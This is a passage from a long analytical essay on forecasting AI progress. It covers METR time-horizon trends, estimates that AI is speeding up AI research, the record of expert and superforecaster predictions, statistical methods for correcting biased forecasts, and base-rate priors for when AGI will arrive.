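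The newsletter Understanding AI lists a series of these results. GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023. The first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours in February 2026. Each model was a considerable advance over the one before, but on a logarithmic graph the results lie near a line that bends upwards. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, about every four months between o1 and GPT-5, and every three months after that. Fithian's flat stretch can't explain the bend, because it made only the early doublings easier.

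In 2025, companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. This mostly made the trend steeper, rather than breaking it as some people had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought the scale-up might bring the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. He saw no very large jump, but the horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

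The slope also depends on the tasks and the dates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. On the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019, including the old results for early models, and 89 days when measured from 2024. Extending the trend 300 days from Opus 4.6's twelve hours gives about 35 hours with the 196-day doubling time and about 124 hours with the 89-day one. Farmer and Lafond's second term describes this problem, since the effect of an error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance ahead.

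Those tasks could not have properly tested either forecast, because METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new results for public models. According to Newsroom America's description of the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding. For example, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

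A steady trend on one measure may therefore be a poor guide to another. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's time horizon with AI companies' internal data on research tasks in ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than in the usual extrapolations. The comparison is inexact, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring and real work often has neither. Still, it gives planners a reason to check which measure a trend is based on before they extend it.

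### When the slope changes

If METR is right that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, the trend line has become steeper. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and compares recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to make the estimate.

The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or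 because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

A single large jump can look like a steeper slope if few data points follow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out, because they kept improving quickly afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. A forecaster who mistakes a jump for a steeper slope will predict too much progress, and the error will grow every year.

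One fast year could also be luck. If progress consists of about four equal jumps a year, there is a 5% chance of eight or more in a given year even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. If it consists of a hundred jumps a year, doubling to 200 by chance is practically impossible. Nobody knows how many independent advances lie behind Anthropic's index, and Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes a lucky run more likely. Evidence about what caused the fast year would therefore strengthen the case for a real change.

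METR claims to have evidence of an acceleration in AI progress, though Anthropic redacted much of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with the research, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If they are right, the process that produces the jumps has changed.

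Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates how much more research work it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress depends on training compute as well as better methods, so doubling the pace would mean finding better methods two to three times as fast. That requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten, because the easier discoveries are used up sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. Both figures are very uncertain, and Cotra's depends on a deliberately simple model.

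Her calculation also shows why the new slope may not last. Before AI helped much, companies kept up the old rate of progress by hiring more people and buying more computers, which made up for discoveries becoming harder to find. When progress is twice as fast, discoveries also become harder to find twice as fast. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new slope. If it stalled, progress would slow, and if it grew faster than discoveries became harder to find, the slope would steepen again.

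## Have forecasts of AI progress missed in a predictable direction?

A forecaster who can't tell from the trend whether AI's faster progress will last might look at how earlier forecasts went wrong. If forecasters have nearly always expected too little, a planner could assume that AI will beat today's forecasts, without knowing what the next surprise will be. Most of the misses since 2021 have underestimated progress, but forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s expected too much.

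### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander scored their median answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that six milestones had come early and six were late. Only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

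The even split suggests the panel was unbiased, but 2023 was too soon to be sure. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026. Nine others with the same date hadn't happened yet, and nobody could call them late for another three years. The direction of the errors also differed by kind of task. Cotra points out in *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, that AI progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

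Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Nine milestones were early, and none were on time or late. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date on the list was 2024 and Alexander was again scoring in 2023. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, we would expect about three of the 32 milestones to come that early. Some had already happened before the survey. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the researchers' median date for this was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, when the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

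Alexander suspects that many of the researchers picked a number of years away that sounded reasonable, rather than a date. People who always say that a hard but possible task is six years away will look right if asked six years before it happens and badly wrong if asked the month before. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical median date moved three years later between them. That is about halfway between no change, which fixed dates would produce, and the six-year shift that a fixed number of years away would produce. Many respondents had probably never thought much about the questions. In 2016, two wordings of essentially the same question about human-level AI produced median answers of 2061 and 2138.

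The largest misses were in mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a third survey, from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

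### Paying for accurate forecasts

People may forecast more carefully when they are paid for accuracy, as they were in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, started in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June 2022. The best score on MATH, the set of competition problems, was about 7% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected in recognizing actions in videos, and somewhat slower in recognizing images altered to fool the software.

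The miss on MATH depended on a single paper that came out one day before the deadline. According to Planned Obsolescence, the best published score until then was about 7%, although the paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the same forecasts would have looked slightly too optimistic compared with the published results.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the contestants. In July 2022 he published forecasts for the following summer, after listing the likely sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that a forecaster can correct a large error within a year.

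Other forecasters did not correct theirs. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, who were either subject experts or superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. The superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the result that AI reached on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The AI experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

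The same tournament also produced large overestimates of progress in other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 10,000. The experts were further off on both questions. It therefore seems unlikely that superforecasters underestimated AI because they are generally reluctant to predict technological change. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

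### A survey that was mostly right

The median forecaster did much better in a survey of forecasts for 2025 by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI compared these forecasts with the results. The 421 participants came mostly through social media and the site's newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
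|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
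| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was very far off. Participants had some help with FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced a score of about 24% while the survey was open. On Cybench, some participants apparently didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would be unwilling to publish high scores in a field so close to hacking.

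Participants expected only about half the companies' actual annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). Part of the error came from the starting figure, which was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

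So even a group that expected very fast progress underestimated revenue, was about right on most benchmarks and overestimated public concern. Some of its best-known members overestimated benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* names three of the group's forecasters whose worst results came from overestimating scores on SWE-Bench Verified or RE-Bench. Cotra, who came third out of the 421, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

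### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low, although a few weeks of the year remain. Many come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys each month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Todd, who expected more progress than most of the panel, joined it in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had passed 32% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a score of about 80% by the end of the year, which was also too low. An optimistic forecast could still be wrong about the date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 293 people answered the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath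 benchmark before 2026?* The answer was no, but AI passed that score within the next nine months.

In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than forecast, but a reader pointed out in the comments that the test had only 15 problems, so the model solved five when the experts had expected about two in 2026. The problems also change over time, which may be why Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

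The panel also forecast time horizons at an 80% success rate, a stricter requirement than usual. The best model in April 2026 had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

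Cotra made ten less numerical predictions for the year, in five pairs. She gave about an 80% chance to the easier task in each pair and about 20% to the harder one. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she scored them in August:

- AI had finished two Pokémon games and solved the hardest problem in that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had thought likely.
- It had proved new theorems of the kind she had thought unlikely, but she wasn't sure that it could write them up well enough for a top journal.
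- It had not organized a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't find a clear case of it organizing a child's birthday party.

She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her median forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of the year was 169. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so it beat that forecast too, assuming Epoch has not rescaled the index since January.

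Revenue has again grown faster than most people expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd forecast $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

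Whether forecasts of AI progress have been too slow depends on who made them. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that almost nobody except the leaders of AI companies expected too much. Things those leaders said would take six months took six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, was also slightly too fast. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the real pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

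### Are AI forecasters any better?

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and they have nearly caught up with skilled people. Metaculus tests them in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Metaculus reports that in the spring of 2026, 173 AI forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions about events in the first five months of the year. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions, and Metaculus compares it with a team of the ten best bots.

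Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time, so the result was a statistical tie. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in the spring of 2026. But the top four individual forecasters in the summer were all human, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

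A second comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation. In October 2025, the institute had fitted a straight line to AI's earlier results and predicted parity in November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028). Parity probably came a few months earlier than predicted, but well within that interval.

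None of this shows that AI is better than people at predicting AI progress. FutureEval's questions are mostly about events a few months away, and a bot trained on people's writing about AI may have learned their mistakes.

### Nordhaus's test

Past misses can improve the next forecast only if they contain information the forecaster hasn't used. The economist William Nordhaus (1987) developed a test for this in *Forecasting Efficiency*. He called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available at the time, and weakly efficient if it makes full use of the forecaster's own earlier forecasts.

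Suppose someone repeatedly forecasts the same outcome, X. If F(t) is their forecast at time t, then their latest revision and their error are

R(t) = F(t) − F(t − 1), and error = X − F(t).

If the forecasts are weakly efficient, neither the next revision nor the forecast error should correlate with past revisions. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, which implies that someone who can predict they will raise their forecast next month should raise it now.

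The test is good at catching people who react too slowly. Suppose that new evidence justifies raising a forecast from 20% to 40%, but a cautious forecaster moves only half of the remaining distance each month. With no further news, their forecast goes from 20% to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%. Each revision is half the size of the one before, so anyone who has seen the first can predict the rest. More generally, if a forecaster covers a fraction k of the distance each time, then

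next revision = (1 − k) × last revision + k × new information,

where the new information is the latest change in what the forecast ought to be.

If past records show that the next revision averages a fraction b of the last one, the forecaster should correct their current forecast by adding b/(1 − b) times the last revision. In the example b is one half, so the correction is as large as the last revision, and someone who has just gone from 20% to 30% should go straight to 40%.

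Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they disliked making large, sudden changes. By contrast, the volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's study of geopolitical forecasts changed their probabilities too much. Correcting for slow reactions without checking the forecasters' record could therefore make a forecast worse.

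Few series of AI forecasts are long enough to test. One of the longest is a Metaculus question about when a general AI will exist. According to Alexander, the forecast date dropped by about 20 years after GPT-3 appeared, drifted back by about 15, and then fell further than before in the spring of 2022. If forecasters had been reacting slowly, the first drop should have been followed by more drops, not a rise. The expert panel has repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average answer rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. Further rises in later surveys would be a sign of slow reactions, but so far there has been only one revision.

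Nordhaus's idea also applies to errors on separate questions. A forecaster who knows that their last forecast was too low should not make the same mistake next time. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have failed this test. When they gave their final answers that autumn, they could have known that forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, but they also underestimated progress on both.

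### How many misses are there?

The misses are weaker evidence of a bias towards predicting slow progress than they first appear, because they are not all independent. ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the nine early milestones in Alexander's second count. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey rise and fall together from one model to the next, perhaps because they all depend on the same general ability.

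If n forecast errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, then their average is only as informative as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With no correlation this is simply n. But five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 are worth only about 1.3 independent ones, and a hundred of them would be worth about 1.4. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly helps. A forecaster learns more by waiting a year or by looking at something quite different, such as revenue.

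The four AI results in the 2022 tournament show how much it matters whether outcomes are independent. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, which is too small to attribute to bad luck. If a single improvement in language models caused all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely result. That is still a bad miss, but a calibrated forecaster would make one like it about once in every 43 such forecasts.

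The sizes of the misses can also mislead. A record score can't fall, so when the best MATH score was 7%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most about six points too high but up to about 87 points too low. In such cases, even forecasters whose medians are too high as often as too low will make their largest errors on the low side. Counting the forecasts that were too low is therefore safer than averaging the errors. Forecasters were too low on three of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest and four of the five in the 2025 survey, though two of the survey's four low forecasts were nearly exact.

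The choice of questions may add to the bias. People usually write benchmarks for tasks that have easily checked answers and that current AI does badly, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Cotra suspects that her milestones were easier for AI than most work because she chose ones she could specify clearly. A forecaster who has always underestimated progress on benchmarks might not underestimate progress on tasks that are harder to specify or check, such as planning a wedding.

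### Shift the forecast or widen it?

A forecaster who has repeatedly missed by a lot can shift the middle of their next forecast, which statisticians call correcting a bias, or keep the middle where it is and widen the range around it. Shifting makes sense if the errors were mostly in the same direction and their cause is likely to persist. If the errors were large but went in both directions, the forecaster should widen the range instead.

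How far to shift depends on the number of independent misses. Suppose a forecaster's predictions of benchmark scores have been too low by 15 points on average, and the individual errors have a standard deviation, s, of 20 points around that average. Before looking at the record, the forecaster thought their bias was probably small, and described it with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation, b, of 10 points. The best correction is then

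shift = average miss × b²/(b² + s²/n),

where n is the number of independent misses. With nine, the forecaster should add about 10 points to the next forecast. If the misses are worth only 1.3 independent ones, they should add about 4.

Whatever the shift, the range has to match the errors. A forecaster whose ranges were suited to errors of 10 points should roughly double them. But misses that share a cause can make the forecaster too confident. When one new model lifts five scores by about the same amount, all five errors will be similar, and the forecaster will seem to have a steady bias and very little random error. The forecasts for next year's model may miss by a very different amount.

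Correcting forecasts by a fixed number of percentage points also works poorly near the ends of the scale. Adding ten points to a forecast of 95% is impossible, and adding ten to a forecast of 2% multiplies it by six. Todd says he used to misjudge this, because on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. It may be better to adjust the dates. Someone whose milestones keep arriving in a third less time than expected can shorten the predicted wait for the next ones by a third.

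The best reason to shift a forecast is a known mistake. Todd says his forecasts were low because in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. By the end of that year he had moved to the fast trend, and his forecasts became more accurate. Adjusting his new forecasts further because of his earlier misses would correct the same mistake twice.

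Cotra's record shows how quickly the direction of error can change. Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, but her forecasts for 2026 turned out too low, so lowering them in response to the 2025 results would have made them less accurate. She forecast revenue of $17 billion for 2025, and the outcome was about $30.5 billion. For December 2026 she predicted an annualized $110 billion but gave a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion, which allows for another year like 2025 without assuming one.

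She was similarly cautious about larger questions. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year. When AI began reaching her milestones earlier than she had forecast, she didn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for such extreme outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, there was no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on risks to humanity by 2100, which supports her caution.

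### "Surprised yet again"

In her 2023 post, Cotra used the misses of 2021 and 2022 to predict that many experts would "soon be surprised yet again", but her main reason was that she thought they were underestimating the cost of future training runs. Both groups in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million, while she thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025 and bring another leap in ability.

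AI companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so her figure is hard to check. Her prediction that experts would be surprised held up well. Most of them didn't expect AI to win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 or to solve a major open problem in mathematics before the 2050s, and the panel's forecasts for 2026 were too low on mathematics and programming. But the median forecasts in the 2025 survey were close on most benchmarks. She also didn't say how many experts would have to be surprised, or by how much, which made her prediction easier to fulfil. She got the direction right partly because she had found a reason for the experts' error and didn't rely on their record alone.

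### When AI was always over-promised

A forecaster looking at the record in 2016 would have been more likely to worry about hype. Some people had argued that AI researchers had promised too much so often that we should assume current forecasts were too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) examined that argument for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was deciding how seriously to take the risks of advanced AI.

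Several early forecasts expected AI to progress faster than it did. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good, who published Turing's method for estimating unseen species, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected them within 50.

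Muehlhauser found that people had exaggerated the hype, though. The most famous example is a 1970 magazine article in which Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many other errors. The worst of the over-optimism lasted from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Senior researchers warned at the time that expectations were too high.

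The surviving forecasts also did not represent what the field as a whole believed. About 70% of those in the best-known collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a small circle of futurists in the 1990s, or people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Scientists who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date. Muehlhauser therefore advised against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern.

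If forecasters in 2016 had corrected for hype, they would have moved their dates later. That would have made their forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds more accurate, but their forecasts for mathematics and language even less accurate. A forecaster who looks only at 2021–2026 would move dates earlier. Both corrections are based on real runs of misses, but those misses don't show which period the next few years will resemble.

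The two periods contradict each other less than they seem to, because the forecasters were answering different questions. Simon, Good and the scientists of 1972 were guessing when machines would match human intelligence in general, and they had no measurements to extend. The recent misses are mostly about test scores a year or two ahead, where there was a trend and many people expected it to slow down. The people building AI expected too much in the 1960s, and the leaders of AI companies have expected slightly too much in the past two years, while sceptics outside the field went from being right in the 1960s to being wrong in the 2020s.

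The recent record is more relevant to forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, and it supports shifting them modestly towards faster progress if they don't already allow for the new trend. It gives much less support for changing a predicted date for human-level AI. Alexander warns that people on both sides treat uncertainty as if it ran in only one direction. When they hear that AI forecasts are unreliable, they conclude that AI must be further away or closer than predicted, depending on what they already believed.

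## Can the timing of a jump be forecast?

A forecaster who correctly expects faster progress may still have no idea when the next jump will come. Even knowing how often jumps happen leaves the timing of the next one uncertain. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a jump every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through t years without one is then 0.8^t, which falls to one half after about 3.1 years. But there is about a 5% chance that the jump comes within three months, and about a 5% chance that it takes more than thirteen years.

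The 20% is a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in the next period if it has not happened yet. Even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly could only give a very wide range for the wait until the next jump. If the rate is constant, the longest wait in the central 90% range is about 58 times the shortest, whether the typical wait is three years or three hundred. A constant rate also means that a jump never becomes overdue. After five years without one at 20%, the median remaining wait is still 3.1 years. The next year is always the most likely single year for the jump, but a forecast that names it will be wrong four times out of five.

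Nobody knows the rate of sudden jumps, so years without a jump are evidence that the rate is low, just as eight jumps in twelve years would be evidence that it is fairly high.

### Sixty-four years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this reasoning to something that had never happened, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since the field began in 1956, and that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. He deliberately ignored how AI works and how good it already was.

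After 64 years without AGI, counting each year as a failed attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But when the field was founded, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The estimate also depends on the unit of time. If each month counts as an attempt, the 91% becomes 99%.

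Davidson's solution was to start from a much lower chance. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, and n years have then failed, the chance for the next year is

1/(N + n/v),

where v is a number of imaginary successes that controls how fast failures lower the estimate. He mostly used v = 1, in which case it takes N failed years to halve the starting chance. His best guess for that starting chance was 1/300. After 64 failures it had fallen only to 1/364, which implies about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Somebody who always expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure.

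The 1/300 comes from comparisons with other long projects. For example, Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that took scientific fields a median of 75 years to achieve. He also cited an estimate that an open mathematical conjecture has about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in a given year. He considered all these comparisons weak, and thought anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 was reasonable. That range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036.

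The forecast also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting by calendar year gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research in general, so each year contained more attempts than in a typical field. With this method, his central estimate rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, it rose to 15%, though much of that increase came from allowing for a later start to serious attempts.

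Anyone who uses such a clock must also predict how fast it will run. In one version of the computing forecast, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) concludes that these adjustments and the choice of historical comparisons matter more than anything else in the method.

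The same problem affects forecasts of smaller jumps. Suppose the 20% chance applies to a year of research at the old pace. If research now goes twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the chance per calendar year rises to 36% and the median wait falls to about a year and a half, but the range around that median is still very wide. Davidson's method spreads its probability fairly evenly, so it can't concentrate the probability of AGI between 2050 and 2070. A narrower forecast requires evidence of how much more progress is needed.

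### Trends that had not yet crossed the ocean

That evidence existed for some of the large jumps in AI Impacts' collection. Until 1957, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by aeroplane. In August of that year, the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, a missile that could cover the distance between Moscow and New York in about 24 minutes instead of 14 hours. Rockets had already been improving more quickly than aircraft for some time, but their speed didn't count in the transatlantic record because they couldn't cross the ocean.

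A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to travel far it must already be moving very fast when its engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the earth, its maximum range grows with the square of that speed. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft at the time. The first missile to cross the ocean therefore had to break the speed record by a large margin.

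Grace thinks someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. If rocket range had been doubling every two to three years and had reached a quarter of the distance needed, the remaining two doublings would take four to six years. That forecast would be far more useful to a planner than a range from three months to thirteen years, and the physics also gives the approximate size of the jump.

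The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, happened in a similar way. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time they could make the roughly 1,600-mile crossing, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for crossing speed reflected sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes all at once.

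People could see that a flight across the Atlantic was close. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first crossing, and several teams were preparing for it. But the newspaper suspended the prize during the First World War, so a forecaster who had correctly extended the trend in aircraft range could still have missed the date by years. The date of the second transatlantic telegraph cable depended even more on accidents. The first cable, which worked for about a month in 1858, had already shown roughly how large the gain would be. The replacement took another eight years, mostly because of a lack of support, and the last year was lost when the cable broke at sea with over a thousand miles already laid.

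These cases are also easier to recognize afterwards. A forecaster in 1950 would have had to pick rockets from among many improving technologies and realize that range was holding them back. For some jumps, there may have been no such trend. Before 1986, physicists understood the leading theory of superconductivity to rule it out at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. The ceramic that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero in 1987 came from a family of materials discovered only the year before.

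### Predicting when an AI ability will appear

The loss of language models falls smoothly as they get larger, which gives AI researchers a trend much like the one in rocket range. If they could find the loss at which the score on a task rises above chance, they could use the scaling law to estimate how large a model they need.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate that point from models that can't yet do the task. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. Their method has five steps.

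1. Take small models, or snapshots of one model during its training, that do no better than guessing.
2. Fine-tune copies of each on different numbers of examples. These copies begin to beat guessing at a higher loss than ordinary models do, and more examples raise that loss further.
3. Describe each set of results by the formula score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the loss before fine-tuning, B is roughly the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise.
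4. Fit a curve for how E changes with the number of examples, D. The best they found was E = k(log D)^α + C.
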